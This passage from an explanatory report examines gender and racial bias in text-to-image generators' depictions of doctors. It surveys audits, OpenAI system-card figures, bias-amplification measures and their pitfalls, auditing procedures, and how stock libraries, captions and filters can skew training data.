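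Women may also appear only in certain specialties, as in Heer-Stavert's images. Among real UK doctors, obstetrics and paediatrics do have the highest shares of women (63% and 61%), but women work in the other specialties too.

The setting in a prompt can lead to stereotyped images even when the prompt doesn't name a job. Girrbach and colleagues tested 1,405 everyday activities alongside occupations, objects and places. Women made up about 88% of the people shown caring for babies and 3% of those mowing lawns. They made up about 24% of the people in images from general prompts about money, such as worrying about it.

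To catch such patterns among doctors, an auditor can record, besides gender, who wears a white coat or scrubs, who is treating a patient rather than only posing, and who stands at the front of a group. The auditor then compares the women with the men, so the number of women limits how reliable the comparison can be. If 7% of the doctors are women, a sample of 1,000 doctors includes only 70 women.

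### Doctors before 2025

Companies have replaced most of the models tested in the older audits, so those audits are mainly of historical interest, but they explain why the doctor became a standard example. In May 2023, researchers at Brown University's medical school generated 2,400 images of surgeons with three tools for a study in *JAMA Surgery*. Fewer than 2% of the surgeons from Midjourney and Stable Diffusion were women, according to Scimex's *AI image generators think 98% of surgeons are white and male*. DALL-E 2 came reasonably close to the real workforce. Adding a country to the prompt produced more non-white surgeons but not always more women.

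A year later, Lee, Morcos and colleagues (2024) did the same for doctors in general in *Demographic Representation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Images of Physicians*. They gave five tools four prompts each, such as "photo of a doctor in the United States", and made 50 images per prompt with each tool, for a total of 1,000. Because the prompts named the country, US workforce figures were a fair reference. Two raters labelled every image, and their agreement (κ) was 0.88 for gender and 0.81 for race and ethnicity.

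Men made up 93% of the generated doctors, compared with 62% of the workforce, and white people made up 82%, compared with 63%. Women made up 38% of the workforce but only 21% of the doctors generated by DALL-E 2, 8% of Midjourney's, 6% of Runway's, 3% of Jasper's and none of Imagine's. With 200 images per tool, sampling error can't explain gaps this large.

These images over-represented Black doctors (12% of the images, 6% of the workforce) and under-represented Asian doctors (4% of the images, 21% of the workforce). Counting only "white" and "non-white" doctors would have hidden this difference.

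### Audits since 2025

Vandewiele and colleagues tested six models that anyone can download, including five of the highest-ranked at the time. They generated 15,000 images, 100 for each combination of model, hospital job and adjective, and labelled them by hand. All six models drew every nurse as a woman. The table gives the percentage of men in the other four jobs, averaged over the adjectives.

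| Model | Surgeon | Cardiologist | Hospital director | Paramedic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanImage 2.1 | 100 | 93 | 85 | 100 |
| HiDream-I1-dev | 100 | 96 | 43 | 93 |
| Qwen-Image | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 23 | 73 | 17 | 9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 92 | 92 | 85 | 67 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 97 | 93 | 82 | 63 |

Qwen-Image generated no women as surgeons or hospital directors in 500 images of each role, although the much older Stable Diffusion XL generated a few.

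The largest audit is that of Girrbach and colleagues. They wrote 3,217 prompts, varied each in five ways ("a person", "someone", "a colleague" and so on) and made 200 images per prompt with each of five models. After filtering, they had 2.29 million images. For 365 occupations, they could compare the images with the US workforce. Where most workers are men, the images showed an even higher share of men in 79% to 88% of the occupations, depending on the model. Where most workers are women, the images showed a higher share of women in only 41% to 63% of the occupations. So the models consistently exaggerated male majorities in the workforce but exaggerated female ones only about half the time. (Comparing the images with a model's training data is a separate test, and can give a different answer.)

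In the most useful result from Heer-Stavert's small test, all eight images of an "NHS" doctor appeared to show someone from an ethnic minority, while all eight of a "UK" doctor appeared to show someone white. The NHS is the UK's health service, so the two prompts describe much the same people, and 58% of doctors on the UK specialist register are white. Eight images per prompt is a very small sample, but such a complete split is unlikely to be due to chance.

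Gupta and Brown compared four generations of Stable Diffusion, with 2,000 images from each, and found men in 76.4% of the 8,000 images. The share was 77.0% for version 1.5, 77.3% for version 2.1, 81.0% for XL and 70.1% for version 3 Medium. Although version 3 Medium, the newest, drew the fewest men, its occupations were on average 29 percentage points from an even split, the same as for version 1.5, the oldest. It drew more women as teachers and social workers, but 98% of its pilots were men. All four models date from 2024 or earlier.

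The true share of men in Gupta and Brown's images may be well below the headline figure of 76%. Their classifier labelled 40% of the nurses from Stable Diffusion XL as men, whereas Vandewiele and colleagues found no men among 500 nurses from the same model. For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, Gupta and Brown report 42% men among nurses, but Girrbach and colleagues found about 96% women in nursing jobs across five models, including that one. Differences in prompts and image size could have contributed to these gaps. Gupta and Brown ran every model at 512 × 512 pixels, half the width that XL was built for, which can spoil faces. But a classifier that mistakes many women for men would produce the same gaps, and their check of 50 images probably included only two or three nurses.

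Kamali, Nasiri and Kamali tested Midjourney on 67 occupations in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (October 2026). They made two images for each occupation, one from a prompt that named the job ("portrait of a doctor") and one from a prompt that described it ("someone who helps people in hospital"). Men appeared in 73.9% of the 134 images, with a confidence interval of roughly 66% to 81%. They appeared in 82.1% of the images when the prompt named the job and 65.7% when it described the job. When the prompt described the job instead of naming it, 13 occupations changed from a man to a woman and two changed from a woman to a man.

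Because that design uses one image per prompt, it works for the average across occupations but can't show how often Midjourney draws women for any single occupation, such as doctor. Midjourney drew women for 11 of the named jobs, including nurse, hairdresser and flight attendant, but not for doctor.

### Generators that draw mostly women

Some audits found the reverse of the usual pattern. In Vandewiele and colleagues' test, FLUX.1-dev drew 77% of surgeons, 83% of hospital directors and 91% of paramedics as women, although the paper's abstract says all the models drew surgeons predominantly as men. Klassert and colleagues used a classifier and different prompts, and also found that FLUX.1-dev drew more women than men. In Beldagli and colleagues' audit, women made up 91% of the intensive care specialists drawn by Leonardo AI and 18% of those drawn by Midjourney. Three of the five models in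 Girrbach and colleagues' audit drew most dentists as women, although about 40% of US dentists are women.

FLUX's results differ between studies. Girrbach and colleagues used simple prompts such as "a person working as a carpenter", and their FLUX images exaggerated male majorities as much as the other models' images did. Vandewiele and colleagues always asked for a portrait and added "high quality, detailed and ultra realistic photography, 4K, HDR". Those words may push the model towards glamorous pictures of women, but nobody has tested this by leaving them out.

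The results for DALL·E 3 are harder to reconcile:

- Choi, Chung and Sun (2026), in *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence*, made 300 images of critical care physicians for adults in July and August 2024. Women made up 78.3%, compared with 27.3% of the real specialists. For the same prompt, Midjourney drew 9.3% women.
- OpenAI's own tests, published in March 2025, found 14% women when the prompt asked for one person.
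- Beldagli and colleagues found 24% women among intensive care specialists in mid-2025, which is nearly the same job that Choi and colleagues tested.
- Klassert and colleagues found about equal numbers of women and men across 151 occupations.

Sampling error is only about five points for the first of these, so it can't explain the differences. The prompts differed, and ChatGPT rewrites a user's prompt before passing it to DALL·E 3. OpenAI could have changed the rewriting instructions at any time. Choi and colleagues suggest a deliberate correction for bias as one possible cause, and 90% of the physicians in their DALL·E 3 images were also non-white, twice the real share. Figures for DALL·E 3 are therefore hard to interpret without the date and the exact prompt.

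The choice of workforce to compare the images with can also reverse a result. Klassert and colleagues used German employment statistics, though they could match the job categories only roughly. They did not find that the generators exaggerated the gender imbalance. In technical and engineering jobs, four of the five generators showed a smaller share of men than German employment statistics do.

### What OpenAI has published

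OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the image generator that replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT, and gives unusually detailed bias figures. OpenAI tested both models on prompts that left the person's identity open, such as "a happy person" and "a doctor", and on prompts for groups. These are the results for single people:

| Measure | DALL·E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
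| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White people | 90% | 67% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Very dark skin | 0% | 0% |
| Gender entropy | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Prompts that gave more than one gender in 20 tries | 35% | 46% |

The newer model was better on almost every measure, and it improved more on race than on gender. The last two rows show that it was still far from balanced. If every prompt had given 79% men, the entropy would have been about 0.74. The reported figure is 0.27 because OpenAI scored each prompt separately, and most prompts gave nearly all men or nearly all women. More than half the prompts gave the same gender 20 times out of 20. A generator that drew the less common gender 10% of the time would produce such a run for only 12% of prompts.

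The same model was close to balanced for groups of people, with 56% men and an entropy of 0.95. Beldagli and colleagues found that Midjourney also drew almost equal numbers of women and men when they asked for ten people at once. A generator can therefore look much fairer when tested with group prompts than with prompts for one doctor.

OpenAI doesn't give a separate figure for doctors, so readers can't tell from the addendum whether the doctors in its generator's images match the medical workforce. OpenAI also says that the numbers don't imply a single correct balance. A separate test checked for unwanted variety, using prompts such as "the founding fathers". The people looked as expected in 97% of cases, up from 92% for DALL·E 3.

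OpenAI's next two system cards no longer report the share of women, the share of any racial group, or an entropy score. *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), from April, reports how well the company's filters catch sexual, violent and other prohibited images. *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September, does the same, with separate results for hate, self-harm and political content. OpenAI may still measure demographics and entropy internally, but customers can't compare the current model with the one from 2025 on these measures.

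### The newest models

Outside researchers have filled only part of that gap. Gupta and Brown tested GPT-image-1, the 2025 model, on five occupations with 20 images each. It drew 80% of programmers as men, compared with 97% to 100% for the Stable Diffusion models, but all 20 of its construction workers were men. At that sample size, the margin of error is up to about 20 points. In January 2026, *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* tested GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini Flash 2.5 Image with larger samples, but its prompts asked for "a person" or "someone" rather than, say, a doctor.

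Dai and colleagues tested four models, including two from 2026, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2. They turned stereotypes that people had written down for earlier research into scenes and left out the stereotyped detail, as in "a person sprinting on a track field". An AI judge then rated how closely each picture matched the stereotype, from 0 to 5. GPT Image 2 averaged 3.49, the highest of the four, and Nano Banana 2 averaged 3.16. Stable Diffusion 3, from 2024, averaged 3.22. When the prompt described a bride beside a groom at an outdoor wedding, all four models drew a white couple.

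The new models would probably have lower average scores on the full set of 4,705 scenes, because Dai and colleagues kept only the 1,831 where a fourth model, Qwen-Image, already leaned towards the stereotype. Stable Diffusion 3, for example, averaged 1.86 on all the scenes and 3.15 on the selected ones. The scores do show that the 2026 models share many of Qwen-Image's stereotypes. GPT Image 2 followed the prompt best of the four, matching it in 99.6% of its images, but it still used stereotypes to fill in what the prompt left out.

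## Testing whether the model amplifies its training data

An output audit shows what share of the doctors in a generator's images are women. It can't show whether the model copied that share from its training images or lowered it, which would be bias amplification. If the model copied it, more diverse training images should improve the output roughly in proportion. If the model lowered it, the developer may also have to change the model or its settings.

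Some studies use "amplification" for a comparison between generated images and the workforce, rather than the training data. Gupta and Brown make this comparison for 20 occupations, and *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) makes it for 75. It can't separate the skew in the training images from any skew the model added, because both contribute to the gap between the generated images and the workforce.

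### The formula

Zhao, Wang and colleagues introduced the measure in *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), a study of software that labels photographs. Women were the cooks in about 66% of the cooking pictures in the training set. On new photographs, the software labelled the cook as a woman 84% of the time. The researchers assumed that the new photographs had the same mix of men and women as the training set, so they attributed the extra 18 points to the software. Across 212 activities, the average increase was about 5 points.

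Labelling software can exaggerate a pattern in its training data because it must pick one answer for each image. If about two-thirds of the people shown cooking are women, the software makes the fewest errors by always guessing "woman" when it can't tell whether the cook is a man or a woman. An image generator learns to produce images in the proportions it was shown, rather than always choosing the likeliest answer, so amplification is more surprising in a generator.

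Seshadri, Singh and Elazar adapted the measure to generated images in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*:

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

In the formula A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|, G is the percentage of women in the generated images of an occupation, and T is the percentage in the training images. Each term is a distance from an even split. If women make up 10% of the engineers in the generated images and 25% in the training images, those distances are 40 and 25 points, so A is 15 points. A score of zero means that the generated images are as skewed as the training images, and a negative score means that they are less skewed.

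The formula can mislead in at least three ways:

- **The majority can change.** Women were 65% of the supervisors in the training images but only 5% to 18% of those Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated. Seshadri and colleagues left such cases out, so their averages omit some of the largest changes.
- **Balanced data can't score below zero.** If T is 50, any chance departure from 50 in the output counts as amplification. The original 2017 measure has a different problem: according to *DPA* (2024), it fails to detect amplification in balanced data.
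- **It ignores how common each group is overall.** Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, made this criticism of the 2017 measure. If women were 45% of everyone in a collection, 41% women among its doctors would be close to average, but the formula would still count it as 9 points of bias.

An auditor should therefore report G and T alongside A.

### Captions that name the unusual case

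Seshadri and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, whose training data were public. For each of 62 occupations, they randomly sampled 500 image-caption pairs from the training data whose captions contained the job title, then generated 500 images with each of four prompts. They labelled both sets with the same classifier and kept only images with one face and a confident label.

For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average amplification was 12.57 points. The results for doctors, who were 40.8% women in the training images, varied widely with the prompt:

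| Prompt | Women in the generated images | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| "A photo of the face of a doctor" | 33.7% | 7.1 points |
| "A portrait photo of a doctor" | 3.8% | 37.0 points |
| "A photo of a doctor smiling" | 14.6% | 26.2 points |
| "A photo of a doctor at work" | 57.6% | Left out, because the majority changed |

(The surgeon figures are harder to believe. Two of the prompts gave 82.5% women, although another 2023 audit found under 2% from Stable Diffusion. Masks and caps may have confused the classifier.)

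The researchers then noticed that many training captions mentioned gender, while their prompts never did. They found a gender indicator in 59.5% of the captions, counting words such as "female", pronouns and gendered first names.

People add these indicators unevenly. Caption writers tend to mention what a reader wouldn't assume, so they call a man repairing a car "a mechanic" and a woman "a female mechanic". In the training data, captions indicated gender for 68% of the images of female mechanics and 30% of those of male mechanics. Across all the occupations, captions were less likely to contain a female indicator when more of the images showed women.

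Women were 17.6% of the mechanics in the training images, or 176 in every 1,000. Removing the images whose captions indicate gender leaves about 56 women and 577 men, or about 9% women. When the model was prompted for a mechanic's face, 1.6% of the results were women. The amplification is therefore 16 percentage points compared with all the training images, but about 7 compared with those whose captions, like the prompt, don't indicate gender.

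In the researchers' own example, the amplification disappears. Women make up 40% of the engineers whose captions state gender and 10% of those whose captions don't, which averages 25%. A prompt for "an engineer" resembles only the captions that don't state gender, so the 10% in the generated images should be compared with the 10% in those captions, which makes A zero.

The round figures of 25% and 10% are better as an illustration than as a measurement. In the paper's detailed results, women make up 20.6% of the engineers in the training images and between 0% and 10.6% of those in the generated images, depending on the prompt and the model version. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) still gives the drop from 25% to 10% as its example of amplification, without mentioning the captions.

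The "paradox" in the title is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses when the data is split into groups. Compared with all the training images of engineers, the model's images appear to include less than half the share of women. But their share of women matches that of the training images whose captions, like the prompt, don't state gender.

### Matching the captions to the prompts

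Captions and prompts also differ in ways other than gender indicators. A random caption with the word "president" may be about the president of a company or a basketball team, while the bare prompt usually produced a national leader. To compare prompts with similar captions, Seshadri and colleagues used a language model to find the 500 captions closest in meaning to each prompt, which they called the nearest neighbours.

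As a final test, they used the training captions as prompts and generated ten images from each. The table gives the average amplification for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Training captions in the comparison | Prompts | Average amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Random captions that mention the occupation | Four short prompts | 12.57 points |
| The same, without gender indicators | Four short prompts | 8.66 points |
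| Nearest neighbours | Four short prompts | 6.76 points |
| Nearest neighbours without gender indicators | Four short prompts | 4.35 points |
| Random captions that mention the occupation | The same captions | 0.68 points |
| The same, without gender indicators | The same captions | 2.05 points |

About two thirds of the apparent amplification disappeared when the researchers chose comparable captions, and the results for version 1.5 were similar. The 0.68 figure makes the model look slightly better than it should, because it includes captions that stated a gender, which the generated images matched 98% of the time. The 2.05 figure is more informative about the model's defaults because it covers captions that did not state a gender.

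### What the captions don't explain

The remaining 4.35 points are unevenly spread across prompts. The average was 8.72 points with "a portrait photo" but only 1.11 with the prompt for a face, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers don't know why the word "portrait" has such an effect.

Some of the remaining amplification may come from the captions. A caption can hint at gender without stating it, for instance by mentioning a beard, and the nearest-neighbour search only partly removes such hints. Some may also come from CLIP, which Stable Diffusion uses to encode prompts. CLIP's training data aren't public, so Seshadri and colleagues couldn't separate its contribution.

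Guidance is another likely source, and it can produce real amplification. Roos and colleagues trained small models on images with a known skew, such as handwritten digits whose background colour usually depended on the digit. The same model's output was less skewed than its training data with weak guidance and few denoising steps, but more skewed with strong guidance.

The number of steps also mattered in Stable Diffusion 2.1, where adding steps raised the share of men in images of lawyers from 94.9% to 98.7%. Roos and colleagues suggest that output made with very many steps comes closest to what the model learned. An auditor should therefore report the settings with any figure for amplification.

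Kim and colleagues counted how often stronger guidance exaggerates an occupation's gender majority in newer models, using 25 occupations with four prompts each. On FLUX.2, it raised the share of men in 96% of the cases where most real workers are men, but raised the share of women in only 40% of the cases where most are women. On Stable Diffusion 3, the figures were 75% and 71%.

Users who asked Stable Diffusion 1.4 for "a portrait photo of a doctor" got a woman about 4% of the time. Correcting the measurement of amplification doesn't change that result, only where a developer should look for its cause.

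### Who appears in LAION-400M

Seshadri and colleagues sampled captions for 62 occupations, while Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues tried to label every person in an entire training collection (*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, 2025). LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B, contains about 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. The researchers had 376 million of the images because some links no longer worked.

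1. Detection software drew a box around each person it found. The researchers discarded boxes less than 30 pixels wide or high, since gender labels become unreliable at that size. That left 200 million boxes in 108 million images.
2. Three AI models labelled a sample of 3 million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The researchers chose 100,000 examples, nearly all of which had the same label from all three models, and used most of them to train a classifier.
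3. They built a second classifier for seven groups that combine race and ethnicity. To find enough examples of each group, they searched the captions for related countries and terms.
4. They applied both classifiers to all the boxes.

On test examples, the gender classifier matched the three models' shared label 97.2% of the time and the race classifier 87.4%. Two people also labelled 648 images. They and the gender classifier never confused men with women, though the classifier sometimes inferred gender from clothing when the person was mostly hidden. On race, the human raters agreed with each other (κ = 0.65) only slightly more than with the classifier (κ = 0.64).

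About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women, and most of the rest were unclear. Women were therefore about 45% of the people identified as either men or women. The classifier labelled people white in about 28% of the boxes, roughly four times the share for Black people, the next largest group. More than half of the boxes had no clear race label, so white people made up over half of those that did.

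Counting the people from each group in a dataset doesn't show how their captions describe them. Girrbach and colleagues searched the captions for 63 words related to crime. Men appeared with these words 57% more often than expected from their share of the whole collection, Black people 51% more often, and people labelled Middle Eastern about three times as often. Adding more pictures of a group wouldn't remove this association if the new pictures had the same kinds of captions.

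### How well the data predict the output

Girrbach and colleagues then tested whether the skew in the data predicts the skew in models. They used more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". For each word, they took the images whose captions contained it and calculated the share that showed women, ignoring images that showed both women and men.

Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 each generated 100 images per word from prompts such as "A picture of a sailor". CLIP doesn't produce images, so the measure for CLIP was how much more strongly it matched each word with pictures of women than with pictures of men.

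The two sets of numbers were strongly related. A straight line fitted to them gave an R² of 0.63 to 0.64 for Stable Diffusion and 0.57 to 0.71 for CLIP, depending on the pictures used to test it. The researchers summarise this by saying that the data predict 60–70% of the models' gender bias. R² is defined as:

R² = 1 − (squared errors around the line ÷ squared differences from the average)

R² is 1 if every word lies exactly on the line, and 0 if the line does no better than guessing the average for every word. An R² of 0.64 therefore means that the line accounts for 64% of the variation between words. R² describes the whole set of words and not any one of them, so this doesn't mean that 64% of the skew in pictures of doctors comes from the training data.

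R² doesn't measure amplification either. Suppose women make up 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the training images for four jobs, and 5%, 35%, 65% and 95% of the generated ones. The model has exaggerated every skew by 5 to 15 points, but R² is 1 because all four jobs lie on a straight line. The exaggeration shows in the line's slope, which is 1.5.

The fit also can't prove that the data caused the skew. The same stereotypes could have shaped both LAION's captions and the private data used to train the text encoder, leaving both skewed the same way. LAION is still the most likely cause, since the model learned from it directly. To find out, someone would have to retrain the model on different data and keep everything else the same.

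It would be just as wrong to treat the unexplained 30–40% as amplification. Girrbach and colleagues mention several other possible causes:

- A word can pick up an association indirectly, from other words that often appear with it.
- The relationship may be curved, although allowing for curves raised R² by only one to three points.
- Amplification in the models could also account for some of it.

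Two features of the study probably also lowered the fit. Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, so LAION-400M was only a stand-in for its training data. The researchers also counted captions with gender indicators, which differ from prompts that don't specify gender.

The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions linked each word to people who weren't white. The study included words that appeared in as few as 100 captions. If about 7% of the people in those images were Black, a word with 100 captions would have only about seven examples of Black people, and fewer of other groups that weren't white. Uncertain race labels make such small counts even less reliable. Girrbach and colleagues suggest repeating the test on rebalanced data.

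### Studies that report real amplification

Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Diffusion*, also compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with its training data and found amplification in most occupations. For each of more than 150 occupations, they used CLIP to search LAION-5B for images that matched a prompt such as "A photo of the face of a firefighter", which gave them 1.83 million images. They then generated 250 images per occupation with the same prompts.

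An occupation counted as amplified if the generated images were more than four percentage points further from an even split than the training images. By that rule, the model amplified the skew in 56% of occupations, copied it in 22% and reduced it in 22%.

The main difference from Seshadri and colleagues' method is that Friedrich and colleagues chose training images by what they showed, not by their captions. A picture captioned "female firefighter" would therefore count towards the training share, even though the prompt didn't mention gender. This mismatch between captions and prompts could have inflated their result too.

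CLIP's own stereotypes could instead have hidden some amplification. If CLIP found mainly men when searching for firefighters, the training data would look more skewed than they are. Friedrich and colleagues set a low similarity threshold to limit this.

With 250 images per occupation, chance also affects the results. Even if a model matched its training data by having a 20% chance of depicting a woman in each image, the share of women in its output would be off by more than four percentage points about one time in nine. Some occupations are therefore probably in the "amplified" and "reduced" groups by chance. The average result is less affected by chance, and it moved away from an even split both for jobs that leaned male in the data and for those that leaned female.

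For classifiers, the evidence of amplification is stronger. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, created artificial groups by inverting the colours of some images. In one version of the data, for example, 20% of the images in one class were inverted and 80% of those in the other. They then checked whether the classifier tied inversion to a class more strongly than the true labels did:

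Δ = share of a group that the classifier puts in a class − share of the group that belongs to it

They averaged these differences over groups and classes, after adjusting the signs so that a positive result meant amplification. The training and test images came from the same mix, so a mismatch like the one between captions and prompts can't explain what they found:

- Classifiers didn't amplify anything when inversion was unrelated to the class, but they consistently did when the two were partly related.
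- Very small and very large models amplified more than those in between.
- Models trained on very small or very large datasets seemed to amplify less.

These results show that training can exaggerate a skew, but not that it does so in image generators. Hall and colleagues measured a forced choice between two labels, while a generator can draw a man for one request and a woman for the next.

Current evidence suggests that Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, both from 2022, mostly reproduced the skew in comparable image-caption pairs in their training data and amplified it by a few percentage points.

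### A test for someone who can see the training data

1. **Find the relevant training pairs.** Search for captions that mention a doctor, using the captions the model actually learned from. In newer models, these may not be the original web text. *i1* (2026), for example, describes an open generator that learned from AI-written captions of cropped images. In that case, the auditor should label the cropped images too.
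2. **Label both sets in the same way.** Use one classifier for the training and generated images, and discard images by the same rules.
3. **Split the captions.** Separate those with gender indicators from those without, and calculate the share of women in each group. Among those without, pick the ones closest in wording to the prompt. AI-written captions may say "man" or "woman" so often that few remain, so report the number.
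4. **Generate the images.** Use several prompts, with at least 500 images for each, at the settings that users normally get. Then calculate A against all the captions and against the matched ones.
5. **Use captions as prompts.** Choose captions that mention a doctor but not a gender, and compare the generated images with the originals.
6. **Repeat with guidance off.** Keep the prompts and the number of steps the same.

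The 95% margin of error for the gap between G and T, written as fractions, is approximately:

1.96 × √(G(1 − G)/n_G + T(1 − T)/n_T)

Here n_G and n_T are the numbers of generated and training images. With 500 of each, and shares of 10% and 25%, the margin is about 4.6 points. A gap of three or four points for doctors alone could easily be chance, but an average gap of that size across 60 occupations would be harder to dismiss.

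If the amplification disappears in step 4, when the captions match the prompt, the model is copying its data, and the developer should examine the training images that have plain captions. If it persists in step 5, the model, its text encoder or its settings are adding to the skew. If it disappears only in step 6, guidance is the main cause.

### A test for someone who can't

Without the training data, nobody can calculate T, so nobody can measure bias amplification itself. If the software lets users change the guidance strength, however, an auditor can measure how much guidance adds. Kim and colleagues split the total gap into two parts:

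output − target = (output − output with guidance off) + (output with guidance off − target)

Suppose 12% of the doctors are women at the normal guidance setting and 30% with guidance off, and the target is 38%. The total gap is −26 points, of which guidance accounts for −18. The other −8 points remain with guidance off, and could come from the training images, the captions or the text encoder.

In theory, a model with guidance off reproduces the mix in its training data, so the 30% is also an estimate of T for captions like the prompt. The estimate is rough because the text encoder may have its own skew. Pictures made without guidance also tend to be less sharp, which can make people harder to label.

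The auditor should repeat the test with several plain prompts, since added descriptions can change the mix of people in the images. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) also calls such changes amplification, but it compares images from two prompts rather than a model's images with its training data.

When a model's training data is secret, researchers can use a public collection such as LAION-400M instead, as Girrbach and colleagues did. The result is reliable only to the extent that the two collections are similar, and they probably aren't if the model was trained mainly on a licensed stock library.

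If the developer of a commercial product discloses neither its training data nor its guidance setting, an auditor can report only how far the output is from a stated reference. The developer could let auditors compare the output with the training data, without releasing any images, by publishing two numbers for each occupation: the share of women among training images whose captions state gender, and the share among those whose captions don't.

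## Tracing the skew to the vendor, the captions, the filters or later tuning

An audit can show that a generator draws too few women as doctors, but a developer who wants to correct this also has to know where the women went missing. The most direct way to find out is to count the doctors at every stage, from the supplier's photographs to the finished product. The figures in this example are hypothetical:

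| Stage | Women among the doctors |
|---|---|
| Images the vendor supplied | 40% |
| Images left after filtering | 36% |
| Filtered images whose captions don't state gender | 22% |
| Output before later tuning, guidance off | 21% |
| Output before later tuning, normal guidance | 12% |
| Output of the finished product | 15% |

The largest drops come from the captions (14 points) and from guidance (9 points). Photographs from another vendor would help little here unless they came with different captions. Outsiders see only the last row, so they have only indirect evidence about the others.

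### What stock libraries sell

A stock library licenses photographs, mostly to advertisers, publishers and web designers. Photographers usually earn money when a customer downloads a picture, so they take pictures they expect to sell, using models and locations they can find nearby. They also attach keywords, and customers are unlikely to find a picture without the right ones.

Search results can reinforce earlier customers' choices. If an image library ranks pictures by downloads, and past customers mostly chose male doctors, new customers will see male doctors first. A developer who licenses the 10,000 most downloaded pictures of doctors could get far fewer women than one who takes a random sample from the same library.

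Demand doesn't always favour men, though. Women in advertising are generally looked at more than men, according to Getty Images' *The Depiction of Men in the Americas*. Stock libraries can track demand closely. Đuđić's *What can stock photo searches tell us about perception of women* reports that Adobe's stock team analysed over 450 million searches from a single year to see how customers' ideas of women had changed.

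Freixa, Redondo-Arolas and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Stock Photography, and Image Banks*, compared 600 images from four platforms. Shutterstock and Getty Images supplied traditional stock photographs, while Lexica (a collection of Stable Diffusion images) and Adobe Stock supplied AI-generated ones. They used standard requests such as "Photography of a smiling person in [location]".

- The traditional libraries over-represented women, and the AI platforms were closer to an even split.
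- White people dominated on all the platforms, though the AI images did slightly better at including Black Americans.
- The AI images favoured young people, while the traditional libraries showed more adults.
- None of the 600 images showed a person with a disability.

The surplus of smiling women doesn't mean that women doctors were overrepresented, because few of the images showed people in professional roles. Many showed leisure activities, make-up and accessories.

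A single vendor's library may be more or less skewed than the web. Men make up a larger share of the people in Google Images than of the US workforce, so a library with many images of women could be less skewed than the web on gender but more skewed on age or disability.

Adding a second vendor may not reduce the skew, because libraries sell to similar customers and photographers can often offer the same picture through several of them. Retail Banker International reported that researchers at Brunel University and Starling Bank looked at 600 of the most popular stock photographs about money and found that women often appeared childlike compared with men across the image libraries.

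To test possible vendors, a developer can take a random sample of several hundred doctor pictures from each one and label them all the same way. Sampling from the full catalogue is safer than sampling from a search page. In a related study, *AI and image banks*, Freixa Font, Redondo i Arolas and colleagues found that results from photo libraries matched the request only about 45% of the time, compared with 60% for AI platforms.

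A stronger test is to train the same model twice, once on each of two vendors' images, with the same sample size, captioning method, filters and settings. If the two versions' images of doctors differ by more than chance would explain, the vendor is the cause.

### Adobe Firefly

Firefly is the best-known generator built largely on one company's library. Adobe (2023) told the US Senate that it trained the first version on photographs in Adobe Stock, openly licensed content and images whose copyright had expired.

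Adobe Stock also contains AI-generated images, which Adobe began accepting in 2022. Adobe estimated that about 5% of the images used to train Firefly were AI-generated, some by its competitor Midjourney, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Creative Bloq summarised in 2024. Adobe could have left these images out, because the library labels them.

At 5% of the total, generated images can't change the overall mix much. If women were 40% of the doctors in the real photographs and 7% of those in the generated images, women would be about 38% of all the doctors. But 5% is an average over all subjects, and the share among pictures of doctors might be higher or lower.

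The current sources are broader. Adobe's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers Firefly Image Model 5, which was trained on more than a billion images. These include the public collection OpenImages, images licensed from rights holders, private collections from other third parties, and freely usable pictures from sites such as Flickr. Adobe also used images generated by its own models. The summary doesn't give Adobe Stock's share of the total, so outsiders can't tell how concentrated the data still are.

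Firefly's output is poor evidence about the photographs in Adobe Stock, because Adobe also adjusts the output. Adobe tells customers that it designs Firefly's images to be representative across gender, age and skin tone. That adjustment could produce a balanced set of images of doctors even if Adobe Stock were heavily skewed.

### Captions and keywords

Captions that state gender more often for women than for men, like those of the "female mechanics" in Stable Diffusion's training data, can skew what a model draws when a prompt doesn't mention gender, even if the training photographs are balanced. Suppose a vendor supplies 500 pictures of women doctors and 500 of men. If the captions state gender for 80% of the women and 20% of the men, only 100 of the 500 pictures captioned just "doctor", or 20%, will show women.

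Stock keywords could cause the same problem. A photographer who expects customers to search for "female doctor" has a reason to add "female", but may see less reason to add "male" to a picture of a man. A developer who replaces the vendor's text with AI-written captions has to check those captions instead.

To test the captions, a developer can keep the same training images, remove gender words from every caption, and retrain the model. If the share of women in the generated images then rises towards their share in the training images, the captions caused at least part of the skew.

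### Filters for sexual and violent images

Developers usually remove some images before training, and a filter that doesn't use gender as a criterion can still remove more images of women than of men. In *DALL·E 2 Pre-Training Mitigations* (2022), OpenAI reported that a model trained on data with sexual and violent images filtered out sometimes generated more men and fewer women than a model trained on the full set.

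OpenAI suggested two reasons. The original images may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and the filter itself may have been more likely to flag images of women. To measure the effect, OpenAI compared word counts in the captions before and after filtering. The frequency of "woman" fell by 14% and that of "man" by 6%.

OpenAI corrected this by reweighting, which makes some of the remaining images count more during training. It trained a simple classifier to guess whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered collection, then gave each image this weight:

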